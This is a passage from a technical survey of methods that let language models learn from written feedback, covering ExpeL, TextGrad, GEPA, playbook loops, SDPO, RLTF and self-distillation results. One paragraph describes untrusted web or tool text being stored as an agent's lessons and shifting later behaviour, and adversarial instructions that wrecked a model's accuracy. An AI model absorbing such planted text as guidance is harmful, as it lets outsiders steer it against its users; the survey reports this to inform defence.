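Xu and colleagues measure a problem's difficulty by the length of the longest series of actions in which each action can still reveal something about the rewards that feedback on earlier actions did not. They calculate this length for a hidden solution with L steps and n options at each step. The lock has L = 3 and n = 10, and the last column gives the worst case for someone trying to open it.

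| Feedback after each attempt | Difficulty grows with | Most attempts needed for the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Whether everything is right | nᴸ | 1,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | nL | 28 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 4 |
| The whole solution | Constant | 2 |

They also prove that learning from words is never harder by this measure than learning from rewards, provided the feedback separates hypotheses at least as well as the rewards would. Their algorithm, HELiX, keeps every hypothesis that fits the feedback. If one action is best under all of them, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it acts on the hypothesis that predicts the highest reward. Over T attempts, the total reward it loses by not always choosing the best action grows no faster than about T^(3/4) · √d, where d is the difficulty. The upper bound on average loss per attempt therefore halves when T rises sixteenfold.

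This supplies part of the theory that Tayal and colleagues find missing, but only for problems like the lock, where each action can be treated separately. It does not cover problems like robot control, where each move changes the state the robot faces next. Nobody can calculate d for a real language model, and the practical version of HELiX relies on a model to propose plausible hypotheses and score actions fairly. It did better than ordinary step-by-step reasoning at the games Battleship and Minesweeper, but it considers several hypotheses per move, while the baseline considers one.

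### Rules from successes and failures

In *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023), an agent practised on training tasks, using Reflexion to retry the ones it failed. GPT-4 then compared a failed attempt with a successful one at the same task and wrote general rules. It also looked for patterns shared by successful attempts at different tasks.

In ExpeL, GPT-4 can add a rule, edit one, or vote it up or down. A new rule starts with a count of 2. An edit or an upvote adds 1, a downvote subtracts 1, and ExpeL deletes the rule when the count reaches 0. On a new task, the agent reads all the rules along with its most similar past successes and gets a single attempt.

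With GPT-3.5 as the agent, this raised the success rate from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA and from 40% to 59% on the household tasks of ALFWorld. Reflexion reached 40% and 54%, but only after three rounds of retries on the test tasks. One rule advised the agent to consider an object's "typical usage" when searching for it, and the agent began looking for pans on the stove instead of in drawers. This general lesson is more useful than the location of one desk lamp. Rules from HotpotQA, rewritten using a few examples from a fact-checking task, also raised accuracy on that task from 63% to 70%.

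Adding the agent's own reflections to the material from which GPT-4 drew its rules lowered HotpotQA accuracy from 39% to 29%, almost back to its starting level. Zhao and colleagues suspect that some reflections described things that had not happened. A reflection on a failure is only a guess about what works, unlike a successful attempt at the same task.

### Criticism in place of gradients and values

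Many applications chain several model calls together, and a bad final answer may be the fault of any of them. Neural networks have a similar problem, which *backpropagation* solves by working backwards from the error to calculate how each weight contributed. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, do the same with criticism. Take a chain in which a prompt produces an answer and a second call evaluates it:

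1. A model reads the answer and its evaluation, and explains how the answer should change.
2. A model reads the prompt, the answer and that criticism, and explains how the prompt should change.
3. A model rewrites the prompt accordingly.

If several later calls use the same text, TextGrad collects the criticism from all of them. It can also revise a single answer instead of a prompt. Revising answers raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions of GPQA from 51% to 55%. On LeetCode Hard, GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems unaided, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad, a difference of roughly two problems between the two methods.

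Yuksekgonul and colleagues call the gradient a metaphor. A rewrite that follows a model's advice may make things worse, whereas a small enough step down a true, nonzero gradient will reduce the error.

Feng and colleagues replaced a different number with words. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the expected return from it, and an agent can estimate this from the next reward and the value of the following state:

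V(s) = average of r + γV(s′)

*Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* (2024) replaces the numerical value of a state with a written evaluation. One model call merges a description of what just happened with the evaluation of the next state, instead of adding a reward to a value. Another call combines several such results, instead of averaging them. For the corridor robot, "moved one cell right" and "the dock is two moves to the right" might become "a good position, three moves from the dock". The written evaluation includes the reason the position is good, which a number such as 7.3 would not.

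In the numerical version, when γ is below 1, each update shrinks the errors in the old estimates, so repeated updates settle on the right values. Repeated written summaries have no such guarantee and could instead lose or distort details. The later version of *Natural Language Reinforcement Learning* also trains the policy and the evaluator on the resulting text, so the method changes weights too.

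### GEPA

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, make the most direct comparison between learning from words and learning from scores. GEPA (short for Genetic-Pareto) improves the prompts of a system that may contain several model calls. It starts with simple prompts, scores them on a set of validation tasks, and repeats these steps:

1. Choose a version of the system from the pool of those kept so far.
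2. Run it on three training tasks, recording its reasoning, its use of tools, its scores and any comments from the evaluator, such as error messages.
3. Have a model read this record, work out what went wrong and rewrite one of the prompts.
4. Run the new version on the same three tasks. If its average score is higher, add it to the pool and score it on every validation task. Otherwise discard it.

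When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the validation tasks.

Step 1 works in an unusual way. GEPA keeps as candidates only the versions that have the best score on at least one validation task. It removes any that another candidate matches or beats on every task, and then chooses at random, favouring versions that lead on more tasks. Suppose the pool holds four prompts:

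| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 75% |
| C | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 25% |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 0 |

GEPA never revises A, because A leads on no task, whereas a search that always revises the prompt with the best average would choose A every time. GEPA also passes over D, which ties for the lead on task 1, because B is at least as good on every task. It may revise C, which has the worst average, because C contains something that works on task 4. A stays in the pool, and GEPA would still return it if the search ended now.

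Choosing prompts this way raised the average score on four of the benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always revising the best prompt. REvolve and RF-Agent keep weaker reward programs for the same reason.

The edits can be extensive. One of the original prompts for HotpotQA was only an instruction to write a search query from the question and a summary of the first search. GEPA expanded it to about a page, adding that the first search usually covers only one of the things the question asks about, and that the second should look for what is missing instead of rephrasing the question. The new prompt also includes an example about the population of Madeira.

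### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beats GRPO by 6 percentage points on average and by up to 20 points, with up to 35 times fewer rollouts. They compared the two methods on six benchmarks using the open model Qwen3 8B, with 24,000 GRPO rollouts per benchmark.

| Benchmark | Start | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, multi-step questions | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
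| HoVer, finding evidence for claims | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA, using an outside model without leaking private data | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| IFBench, following exact instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

The factor of 35 comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 rollouts GEPA used to find its best prompt, not the rest of its search. GRPO used about seven times GEPA's full rollout budget on IFBench and six times on average. GEPA's best prompt on IFBench scored less than two points higher than the original prompt.

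Almost all of GEPA's lead over GRPO comes from HotpotQA and HoVer. On the other four benchmarks, their averages differ by only 0.7 points. In HotpotQA and HoVer, GEPA's feedback identified the relevant documents the system had not yet found, while GRPO received only a score. This supports the case for informative feedback, but it doesn't show that editing prompts works better than changing weights when both methods get the same information.

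GRPO might also have done better with more tuning or longer training. Agrawal's group tried several settings by hand, and for most tests used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. When the group trained all the weights on a simpler version of HoVer, the gap was similar. But 24,000 rollouts may have been too few, since the group notes that other projects use up to hundreds of thousands.

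GEPA works on models whose weights are private, which is a clear practical advantage. It raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average from 53.0 to 65.2, while TextGrad raised it to 59.1. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average to 62.0 without any changes.

### Which parts of the loop matter

By 2026 there were many such methods, each tested with different models and tasks. In *Reflective Context Learning*, Vassilyev, Berrios and colleagues (2026) put the main ideas into a single loop and tested them separately. The agent works from a *playbook*, a list of rules in its prompt. After each round, Claude Opus 4.6 diagnoses failures and edits individual rules. The researchers tried six additions to this loop, using two small agent models on web research, ranking answers and coding tasks in simulated apps, for eight comparisons in all.

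Removing *grouped rollouts* from the full set of six added components hurt performance in seven of the eight comparisons and made no difference in the other. Grouped rollouts run the same task three times so that Claude can compare a success with a failure, as in ExpeL. Removing *failure replay*, which brings failed tasks back in later rounds, hurt performance in six comparisons and caused the largest single drop, 18 points on web research. The full set was the best configuration in only one of the eight comparisons, so adding more components does not reliably improve a loop.

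Some of the additions that were most useful on their own don't require the agent to attempt more tasks. One is a running log of past edits and the reasons for them, which helps the editor avoid undoing a change that worked. Another is a requirement that each diagnosis specify whether the failure came from a gap in the playbook, from chance or from a task that is too hard.

In the same experiments, GEPA's playbooks did worse than the starting playbook in three of four comparisons on the app tasks, by between 2 and 9 points. The agents already solved 64% to 82% of these tasks, so there was less room for improvement than in Agrawal's experiments, and a bad edit could do more harm. Vassilyev's group also used GEPA's lightest search setting.

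### When each trial is expensive

Reflection should be most valuable when an agent can make only a few attempts. *MDForge* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on programs that simulate how strongly small molecules bind to a larger "host" molecule. Simulating each small molecule takes about two hours on a graphics processor. For each of three hosts, an agent learned from four molecules, writing and revising programs until five had run successfully. The researchers then tested how well the agent's best program ranked molecules the agent had not used.

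Agents that received no feedback, or only another model's criticism of the code, never produced a program that ran. An agent that received a written summary of each trial, as in Reflexion, got all its programs to run but ranked the molecules poorly. MDForge adds measurements from each stage of the simulation. Three models with different specialities discuss these measurements before recommending a change. For the first host, MDForge's program put about 35 of 45 pairs of molecules in the right order, compared with 28 for the agent that used summaries. MDForge also did better on the second host, but the two tied on the third, which had only five test molecules.

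Without the stage measurements, MDForge's program for the first host improved until the third trial and then became almost useless. The three specialists still discussed every trial, but the agent could not tell a good edit from a bad one and discarded a working program. As with Eureka's reward reflection, verbal feedback helped when it explained measurements.

The group also used the best program to rank ten new molecules and sent the top one to a laboratory, which confirmed that it binds very tightly. Nobody measured the other nine, so the test doesn't show that the ranking was right.

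### What can go wrong with stored lessons

A bad rule in a shared playbook affects every later task until something removes it, whereas a bad reflection in Reflexion affects only one task. In the experiments by Vassilyev's group, the basic loop's rules lowered one agent's accuracy at ranking answers from 67.2% to 62.7%. The rules described step-by-step procedures, which seem to have interfered with a task that calls for a single judgement. ExpeL's votes can remove bad rules, but only if the voting model identifies them as bad.

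New lessons can also displace old ones. Vassilyev and colleagues tracked 57 app tasks during training. Every configuration solved each task at some point, but no single playbook solved more than 93% of them. Even in the most stable configuration, the current playbook failed about seven tasks on average that a playbook from the previous five rounds had solved.

Lessons also go out of date when a website or tool changes, as Tayal and colleagues point out, and relevant lessons become harder to find as the store grows. ExpeL puts its whole list of rules into every prompt. This worked because the list was short, but Zhao and colleagues expect that an agent that keeps learning would have to select which rules to read.

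The most serious problem is text from untrusted sources. An agent that reads web pages, messages or tool outputs may mistake something in them for feedback and store it as a lesson. That lesson can then influence later, unrelated sessions, and Tayal and colleagues warn that this can gradually shift the agent's behaviour. Even irrelevant text can do harm. Agrawal's group ran GEPA in reverse to search for instructions that make a model fail, and found that adding a few unrelated facts to a prompt cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on AIME from 76% to 10%.

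Because the lessons are in plain language, people can read them and delete the bad ones, which nobody can do with a model's weights. But a false rule can look sensible. Testing each change before keeping it, as GEPA does, catches rules that lower the score on the test tasks, but it would miss a rule that does harm only in situations those tasks don't cover.

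## Training model weights on written feedback (2025–2026)

GEPA and the playbooks store the lessons from feedback in the prompt. Training can instead store them in the weights, so that the model does better on its first attempt at a new question, before it receives any feedback. Training a model to revise its answers does not guarantee this, because the model can get better at using critiques without improving its first drafts.

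### Feedback as a label

One approach treats feedback as a label on the answer that received it. A *feedback-conditioned policy*, which Luo and colleagues used in 2025, learns π(y | x, f), the probability of answer y given question x and feedback f. Suppose a model writes a sorting function and a reviewer comments "correct, but slow on long lists". The training example puts the question and the comment in the prompt, and the model learns to predict the function it wrote. After training, a developer adds favourable feedback such as "correct and fast" to a new question, and the model writes the kind of answer that tends to receive that feedback.

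Even a bad answer is useful here, because it shows what earns a bad comment. But Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* that this approach treats feedback as a goal and does not use it to find the faulty part of a failed answer. If the comment is "crashes on an empty list", the model learns to associate the comment with the whole function but does not learn which line caused the crash.

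### SDPO: rereading an attempt with the feedback in view

Hübotter's group uses feedback to find the faulty part. Their method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), gives one model two roles. The *student* sees only the question, while the *self-teacher* also sees the feedback. Training a model to match its own better-informed predictions is called *self-distillation*. One round goes as follows:

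1. The student writes several answers to a question.
2. The environment checks each answer and returns feedback, such as an error message.
3. The self-teacher reads the question and the feedback, then calculates how probable each token of the student's answer is. It does not write a new answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the self-teacher's.

In the group's example, the question asks for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model Qwen3-8B writes `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With this feedback in view, most of the answer remains about as probable as before, but the tokens that extend the range to n become less probable. Each token's advantage is the change in its log probability:

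A = log π(token | question, feedback) − log π(token | question)

Both probabilities also depend on the part of the answer already written. Suppose the probability of the plus sign after n falls from 0.6 to 0.06. Its advantage is log 0.06 − log 0.6 = −2.3, so training makes the plus sign less likely at that point. If the probability of a closing bracket there rises from 0.3 to 0.9, its advantage is 1.1, so training makes the bracket more likely even though the student never wrote it. GRPO would give every token in the answer the same advantage.

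The formula comes from minimising the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. At each position, with π for the student's probabilities and π_T for the self-teacher's, it is

KL = Σ π(token) · [log π(token) − log π_T(token)]

where the sum covers every possible next token. The bracket is −A. When the weights change, the sum changes because π changes outside the bracket and because log π changes inside it. The second effect cancels out, since probabilities always add up to 1. The gradient is therefore the average of −A · ∇log π, and reducing the divergence is the same as following a policy gradient with advantage A. SDPO holds π_T fixed during each update. Otherwise the model could reduce the divergence by teaching the self-teacher to ignore the feedback.

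Rereading a finished answer takes little extra time, because a model can process all of its tokens at once but has to write a new answer token by token. The self-teacher needs to change slowly. When it used the student's latest weights, training eventually broke down, and the best accuracy on a coding benchmark was 36.1%, compared with 49.3% when it used a moving average of the student's past weights.

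The feedback in SDPO is often a solution. If another of the student's attempts at the same problem succeeded, SDPO shows that attempt to the self-teacher. It uses the error message only when every attempt failed, a case in which GRPO provides no learning signal.

### SDPO's first results

The coding benchmark was LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming-contest problems. Qwen3-8B solved 27.9% of them before training, 41.2% after training with GRPO and 48.8% with SDPO. SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts.

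In science and tool-use tasks, where the environment reports only whether an answer is right, the self-teacher could use only successful attempts. Averaged over five subjects and two models, SDPO reached 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO's answers were also less than a third as long on average. On one chemistry question, the SDPO-trained model answered correctly in 764 tokens, while the GRPO-trained model wrote 5,549, including a remark that it was going in circles, and chose the wrong option.

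SDPO's gain could come from the feedback or from scoring each token separately. A version that averaged SDPO's advantages over the whole answer still beat GRPO on the coding problems, but full SDPO did better, so both seem to contribute. SDPO also depends on a model that understands feedback. It did worse than GRPO with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and its lead grew with model size in the Qwen3 family.

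### RLTF: learning from revised answers

Error messages are usually available whenever a program runs, but critiques from a person or a stronger model may be available only during training. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces two methods for the second case, together called RLTF. In both, the model answers a question, a judge writes a critique, and the model answers again.

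RLTF's first method trains the model to give its revised answer to the original question without seeing the first attempt or the critique. SDPO instead rescores the first attempt.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. The usual GRPO baseline would be the average score of the revised answers. Suppose the model makes eight attempts per question and the critiques are so helpful that 95% of revisions succeed. All eight revisions then succeed in about 66% of groups (0.95⁸), so every score equals the baseline and the model learns nothing from the revisions. This happens even if most first attempts still fail, and it happens more often as the critiques improve.

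Song's group instead subtracts the average score of the first attempts. If two of the eight first attempts were right, the baseline is 0.25, so a correct revision has an advantage of 0.75 and an incorrect one has −0.25. When all the revisions are correct, their advantages are zero only if all the first attempts were correct too.

A second complication is that the model wrote each revision with the critique in view. Strictly, training should weight each revision by its probability without the critique divided by its probability with it. These weights can be extreme. If each of 200 tokens is 95% as likely without the critique, the weight for the whole answer is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. Song and colleagues left the weights out. This biases the update, but they found that training was steadier and more successful than with two versions that limited the weights.

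### RLTF: predicting the critique

The second method adds another training objective, in which the model reads its own answer and learns to predict the judge's critique. This lets the model learn from failed attempts that earn no reward. On one type of puzzle, Binary Matrix, the untrained model was right 0.1% of the time, so it would need about 1,000 attempts to earn its first reward, but the judge can critique every failure. Song and colleagues also argue mathematically that predicting critiques shapes parts of the model that rare rewards barely affect, though their argument assumes a simplified policy and attempts drawn only from the untrained model.

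The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B as the learner and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge. The table shows first-attempt scores without a critique, as percentages except in the last row. The third column is for GRPO training on both attempts, with the critique given between them.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, two attempts | Learning from revisions | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
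| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| WritingBench, out of 10 | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

Training with critiques under ordinary GRPO hardly changed first attempts on most tasks, although Binary Matrix was a striking exception. Both RLTF methods did much better on the other two puzzles. Their gains were smaller in mathematics, where the test problems differed more from the training problems.

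The judge has about 30 times as many parameters as the learner, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge in the judge's critiques that GRPO had no access to. When the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, learning from revisions worked less well. The content of the critiques therefore matters, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of good explanations from that of extra knowledge.

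A model that has learned to predict critiques can also criticise its own answers after training. On two tasks, this improved accuracy for the first few rounds, after which accuracy levelled off.

*More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin et al., 2026) applies a similar scheme to product recommendations. A language model playing a customer reviews each suggestion, the recommender revises it, and training uses both the original and the revised suggestions. The recommender no longer needs the simulated customer after training.

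### SDPO on problems it has not seen

SDPO's 48.8% came from a test on the same 131 problems the model had trained on. Training used half of each problem's test cases, and the final evaluation used all of them. In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) split the problems into two equal groups and trained on only one. The table shows the change in percentage points after 200 training steps, averaged over four runs.

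| Model | SDPO, training problems, same tests | SDPO, training problems, new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +23.1 | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +22.5 | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +18.3 | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

The model trained with SDPO had learned to solve the training problems properly, since its programs also passed most of the new test cases, but it had not become better at programming in general. It wrote fewer distinct programs for each training problem than the model trained with GRPO, which suggests that it had memorised particular solutions.

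Each group had only about 65 problems, so SDPO's change of −0.5 points is effectively zero, and GRPO's gains amount to two or three problems. GRPO, too, improved far more on its training problems than on new ones. But GRPO outperformed SDPO on new problems with all three models, and Olmo's drop of 9.9 points is too large to dismiss as chance.

The re-test also reproduced the original result. After 80 steps, about where the first experiment stopped, SDPO scored higher than GRPO on the training problems with every model. By 200 steps, GRPO had overtaken SDPO with both Qwen models. The original comparison therefore measured how fast the two methods learned a fixed set of problems.

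### Science questions and other subjects

The original science and tool-use tests used separate questions for training and testing, so they do not have this flaw. When Adhinarta and colleagues repeated them with Qwen3-8B, average scores rose from 49.6% to 66.1% with SDPO and 67.0% with GRPO. SDPO did better in chemistry (77.7% vs. 68.9%) and GRPO did better in tool use (66.3% vs. 53.5%).

They then tested each trained model on the four subjects it had not trained on. The table shows the average change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

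| Trained on | SDPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials science | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | +0.9 | −2.1 |

Hübotter's group had found little forgetting. After SDPO training on the coding problems, their model's average score on tests of general knowledge, writing and following instructions fell only from 43.5 to 42.4, slightly less than with GRPO. The difference may come from the information given to the self-teacher. The science questions are multiple choice, so a self-teacher given a correct answer can pick the right one of the four options without doing any chemistry. A student trained to match its probabilities could learn to skip the reasoning. Adhinarta's group did not test this explanation.

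### The direction of the updates

Adhinarta and colleagues also compared the direction in which each method would first move an untrained model's weights with the direction that would most quickly raise the reward on new problems. The cosine of the angle between the two is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. If it is negative, a small step in the method's direction lowers the reward on the new problems.

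With Qwen3-8B, the cosine was 0.12 for GRPO and −0.17 for SDPO. With Olmo, it was 0.42 for GRPO and 0.06 for SDPO. The result for Qwen3-14B is inconclusive, because SDPO's value of 0.01 has a margin of error of 0.11. SDPO's direction hardly varied between runs, while GRPO's varied a lot. SDPO therefore gives a much less noisy signal, as its designers intended, but averaging over more attempts would not correct its direction.

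These measurements are consistent with the coding results, although they cover only the start of training. They also use a GRPO gradient as the reference, which may favour GRPO somewhat.

Adhinarta's group proved that the directions would agree for an ideal teacher. When answers are either right or wrong, the ideal teacher is a copy of the student in which every right answer is more probable, by the same factor, relative to every wrong one. A model that has just read an error message or someone's solution may not resemble this ideal teacher at all.

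### When the solution leaks

Another group introduced On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD) at almost the same time as SDPO. It works much like SDPO, except that the self-teacher sees a reference solution from the training data. *Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained this way began to refer to a solution it did not have. On one statistics question, it wrote that "the reference solution says" no, which contradicted its own calculation, and rechecked its work. Such references became more frequent over 100 training steps, while accuracy on separate test questions peaked within the first 10 to 20 steps and then fell.

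Yang's group calls this *information leakage* and traces it to the training objective. Suppose a problem can be solved by factoring or by substitution, and the reference solution is equally likely to use either. A self-teacher that has read the solution knows which word comes first. The student cannot know, so the best it can do is to give each word a probability of 50%. That leaves a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, however capable the student is. In general,

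training loss = loss the student can remove + I

where I, the *mutual information*, measures how much the solution reveals about the next token beyond what the question and the answer so far already reveal. The student cannot reduce I by reasoning better. It can still lower its loss on the training problems by memorising which solution belongs to which question.

The extra term has no effect on the average update, because the pulls towards different solutions cancel out, so the theorem does not prove that performance must fall. Yang and colleagues argue that real training never uses the exact average. Once the student has learned what it can, they say, these pulls make up most of each update and their effects accumulate. The early peak and later decline fit this account, but other processes could produce the same pattern.

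Their remedy, RLSD, uses the reward to determine whether a token should become more or less likely, and the self-teacher only to determine by how much. On five benchmarks that combine images and text, RLSD's average score after 200 steps was higher than GRPO's after 400. But because the reward sets the direction, RLSD, like GRPO, presumably learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. Learning from such groups was one of SDPO's main attractions.

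In *DemoPSD*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep the self-teacher's direction but rely on it less where it disagrees strongly with the student. They report better accuracy than SDPO on science questions. On GPQA, a separate set of science questions, SDPO's accuracy gradually declined while their method's held up. However, strong disagreement does not always indicate leakage. In the example of the range that should not include n, the self-teacher disagrees most at the token the student got wrong.

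### A better teacher can make the student worse

SDPO is based on the assumption that moving the student towards a better-informed self-teacher improves it. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) proves that this assumption can fail even when the teacher earns a higher average reward. In the paper's counterexample, the three possible answers are an excellent one worth 1, a mediocre one worth 0.5 and a bad one worth 0. The probabilities below are illustrative.

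| | Excellent | Mediocre | Bad | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 10% | 60% | 30% | 0.40 |
| Teacher | 50% | 2% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Student after an SDPO-style step | 13.7% | 49.7% | 36.6% | 0.385 |
| Student after a DistIL step | 14.0% | 54.2% | 31.8% | 0.411 |

The teacher is better on average because it gives the excellent answer far more often. But it almost never gives the mediocre answer, so the log ratio for that answer is very large in magnitude. The SDPO-style step multiplies each of the student's probabilities by (teacher / student)^0.1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. This sharply lowers the probability of the mediocre answer, and much of the freed probability goes to the bad answer. The average reward falls from 0.40 to 0.385.

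The remedy, DistIL, changes what training minimises. Its loss at each position is

−Σ π_T(token) · log π(token)

which weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of by a log ratio. To a first approximation, a small step then mixes the two distributions. In the last row, the student is 90% its old self and 10% teacher, so it gains 10% of the difference in reward between them. Agrawal and colleagues (not the group behind GEPA) prove that this holds in general if the steps are small, the teacher really is better on average, the student can represent the change, and the distribution of partial answers it faces stays fixed.

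The counterexample describes a single idealised step. A student that kept moving towards this teacher would eventually match it and earn 0.51. In real self-distillation, however, the feedback differs from one attempt to the next, so the teacher changes before the student can match it.

DistIL also accounts for the later effects of early choices, which SDPO ignores. SDPO corrects each token only for the disagreement between the model and its self-teacher at that token. If the model picks an unsuitable algorithm in its first line and the self-teacher disagrees only 20 lines later, SDPO corrects the later line but not the first. DistIL adds a second term that penalises each token for the average mismatch in everything that follows it. In a two-step example constructed for the paper, training without this term stays at an average reward of 1/3, while training with it reaches 2/5.

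On the science questions, DistIL averaged 76.1% with Qwen3-8B after five hours of training, compared with 73.0% for SDPO and 71.1% for GRPO. On LiveCodeBench, it solved 48.2% of problems, compared with 46.7% for SDPO and 40.5% for GRPO. The coding experiment follows SDPO's setup, apparently including training and testing on the same problems, so it does not show whether DistIL generalises better. Adhinarta's re-test covered only SDPO and OPSD, not DistIL. The science results are more informative, but they do not show whether DistIL avoids SDPO's losses in other subjects.

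### Error messages, critiques and full solutions

Much of the case against self-distillation comes from experiments in which the self-teacher sees a complete solution. In *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of self-distillation in mathematics, Robert and Qader (2026) argue that feedback is riskier the more directly it gives away the answer. They rank the bare final answer as the most dangerous, followed by worked solutions, with plans and lists of criteria safer and error messages among the safest. They acknowledge that the evidence only partly supports this ranking.

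Kara and Ersoy compared a full solution with a critique that copied the student's correct steps and rewrote only the wrong ones. Accuracy was 5.27 percentage points higher after training with the critique. The full solution changed the self-teacher's probabilities at every token, including those in correct steps, whereas the critique changed them only where the student had gone wrong. But a separate model wrote the critiques, and the rewritten steps gave away part of the solution. The result supports targeted critiques but provides little evidence about error messages.

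In *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, Qiu and Agarwal (2026) show that a self-teacher can use a solution to solve a problem without noticing where the student went wrong. They gave Qwen3-8B mathematics problems that it had failed 12 times in a row, and it solved them 59% of the time with the solution in the prompt and never without it. But when they showed models of three sizes a partly finished attempt containing an error and asked whether it was correct so far, the models spotted only 13% to 26% of the errors, even with the solution. Self-distillation uses token probabilities rather than a verdict in words, but these did not reliably favour correct attempts either.

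Some of OPSD's success had nothing to do with the solutions. Qwen3 models can answer directly or after a long block of reasoning, called *thinking mode*. The biggest improvements came from a self-teacher in thinking mode and a student that answered directly. Adhinarta's group varied what such a self-teacher saw and measured Qwen3-8B's direct answers on three mathematics competitions:

| Shown to the self-teacher | Accuracy |
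|---|---|
| No training | 19.3% |
| The right solution | 33.1% |
| The solution to a different problem | 33.2% |
| No solution | 44.6% |

The student had learned to reason at length even when thinking mode was off. When the self-teacher answered directly, accuracy stayed between 19% and 21% regardless of which solution the self-teacher saw. Qiu and Agarwal found the same pattern on five competitions. Students did better when their self-teachers had not seen the solution, by 15.2 percentage points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. A smaller model showed no clear difference.

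These findings do not apply directly to error messages, which reveal far less. Hübotter and colleagues made the best direct comparison by training Qwen3-8B on the coding problems with different kinds of feedback. After 60 steps, it solved 39.9% of them with error messages alone, 42.6% with its own successful programs alone and 48.3% with both. Adding the failed attempt to the self-teacher's prompt lowered the 48.3% to 44.5%, because the self-teacher then tended to stick with that attempt. The model was again tested on the problems it had trained on, so these results only show which feedback helps it learn those problems.

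Another of their experiments avoids this objection, because its only aim was to solve one hard problem. The model attempted the problem repeatedly, and SDPO updated its weights after each batch of 16 attempts. Until the first success, the self-teacher has no correct program to copy, so the model can learn only from the feedback on its failures. The researchers used nine problems on which, before this training, the model had less than a 3% chance of succeeding even once in 64 attempts. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for independent attempts and 35.6% for putting the accumulated feedback in the prompt without training.

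One of the nine problems was solved only by SDPO, which first succeeded on attempt 321. The sample is small, and because it includes only problems that at least one method solved, success rates would be lower on hard problems in general. The comparison between methods is still the clearest evidence that training on error messages can teach a model something it could not learn from its own successes, at least about the problem it is working on.

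## Reward-writing methods compared, and whether high scores mean the intended behaviour (2026)

By 2026 there were more than a dozen ways to have a language model write rewards for another agent, but few comparable results. Sun and colleagues tested CARD and Gao and colleagues tested RF-Agent, using different models and entirely different tasks. To compare RF-Agent with REvolve, which nobody had run on RF-Agent's tasks, Gao's group rebuilt REvolve with automatic feedback in place of human feedback. Because of that change, beating the rebuilt version is only weak evidence that RF-Agent would beat the original.

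*A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, published in October 2026 by researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, the University of Edinburgh and Anthropic, introduces BIRD, a benchmark that removes most of these differences.

### Fourteen methods in one framework

BIRD divides reward design into five stages: writing rewards, checking the code, training policies, evaluating them and selecting what to keep. A short settings file defines each method by listing an option for every stage, and methods that share an option run the same code for that stage. Eureka and RDA, for example, score policies differently, but both keep the highest-scoring reward, so they share the code that ranks rewards and breaks ties.

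The framework covers 14 methods, of which the researchers tested six: Eureka, REvolve, RF-Agent, R\*, CARD and RDA. Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards. Each search ran five rounds of eight rewards and trained one policy per reward, 40 in total. The exception was CARD, which writes one reward at a time and trained only four policies per search. Within each benchmark, all policies used the same learning algorithm, settings and number of steps. REvolve again ran without its human judges.

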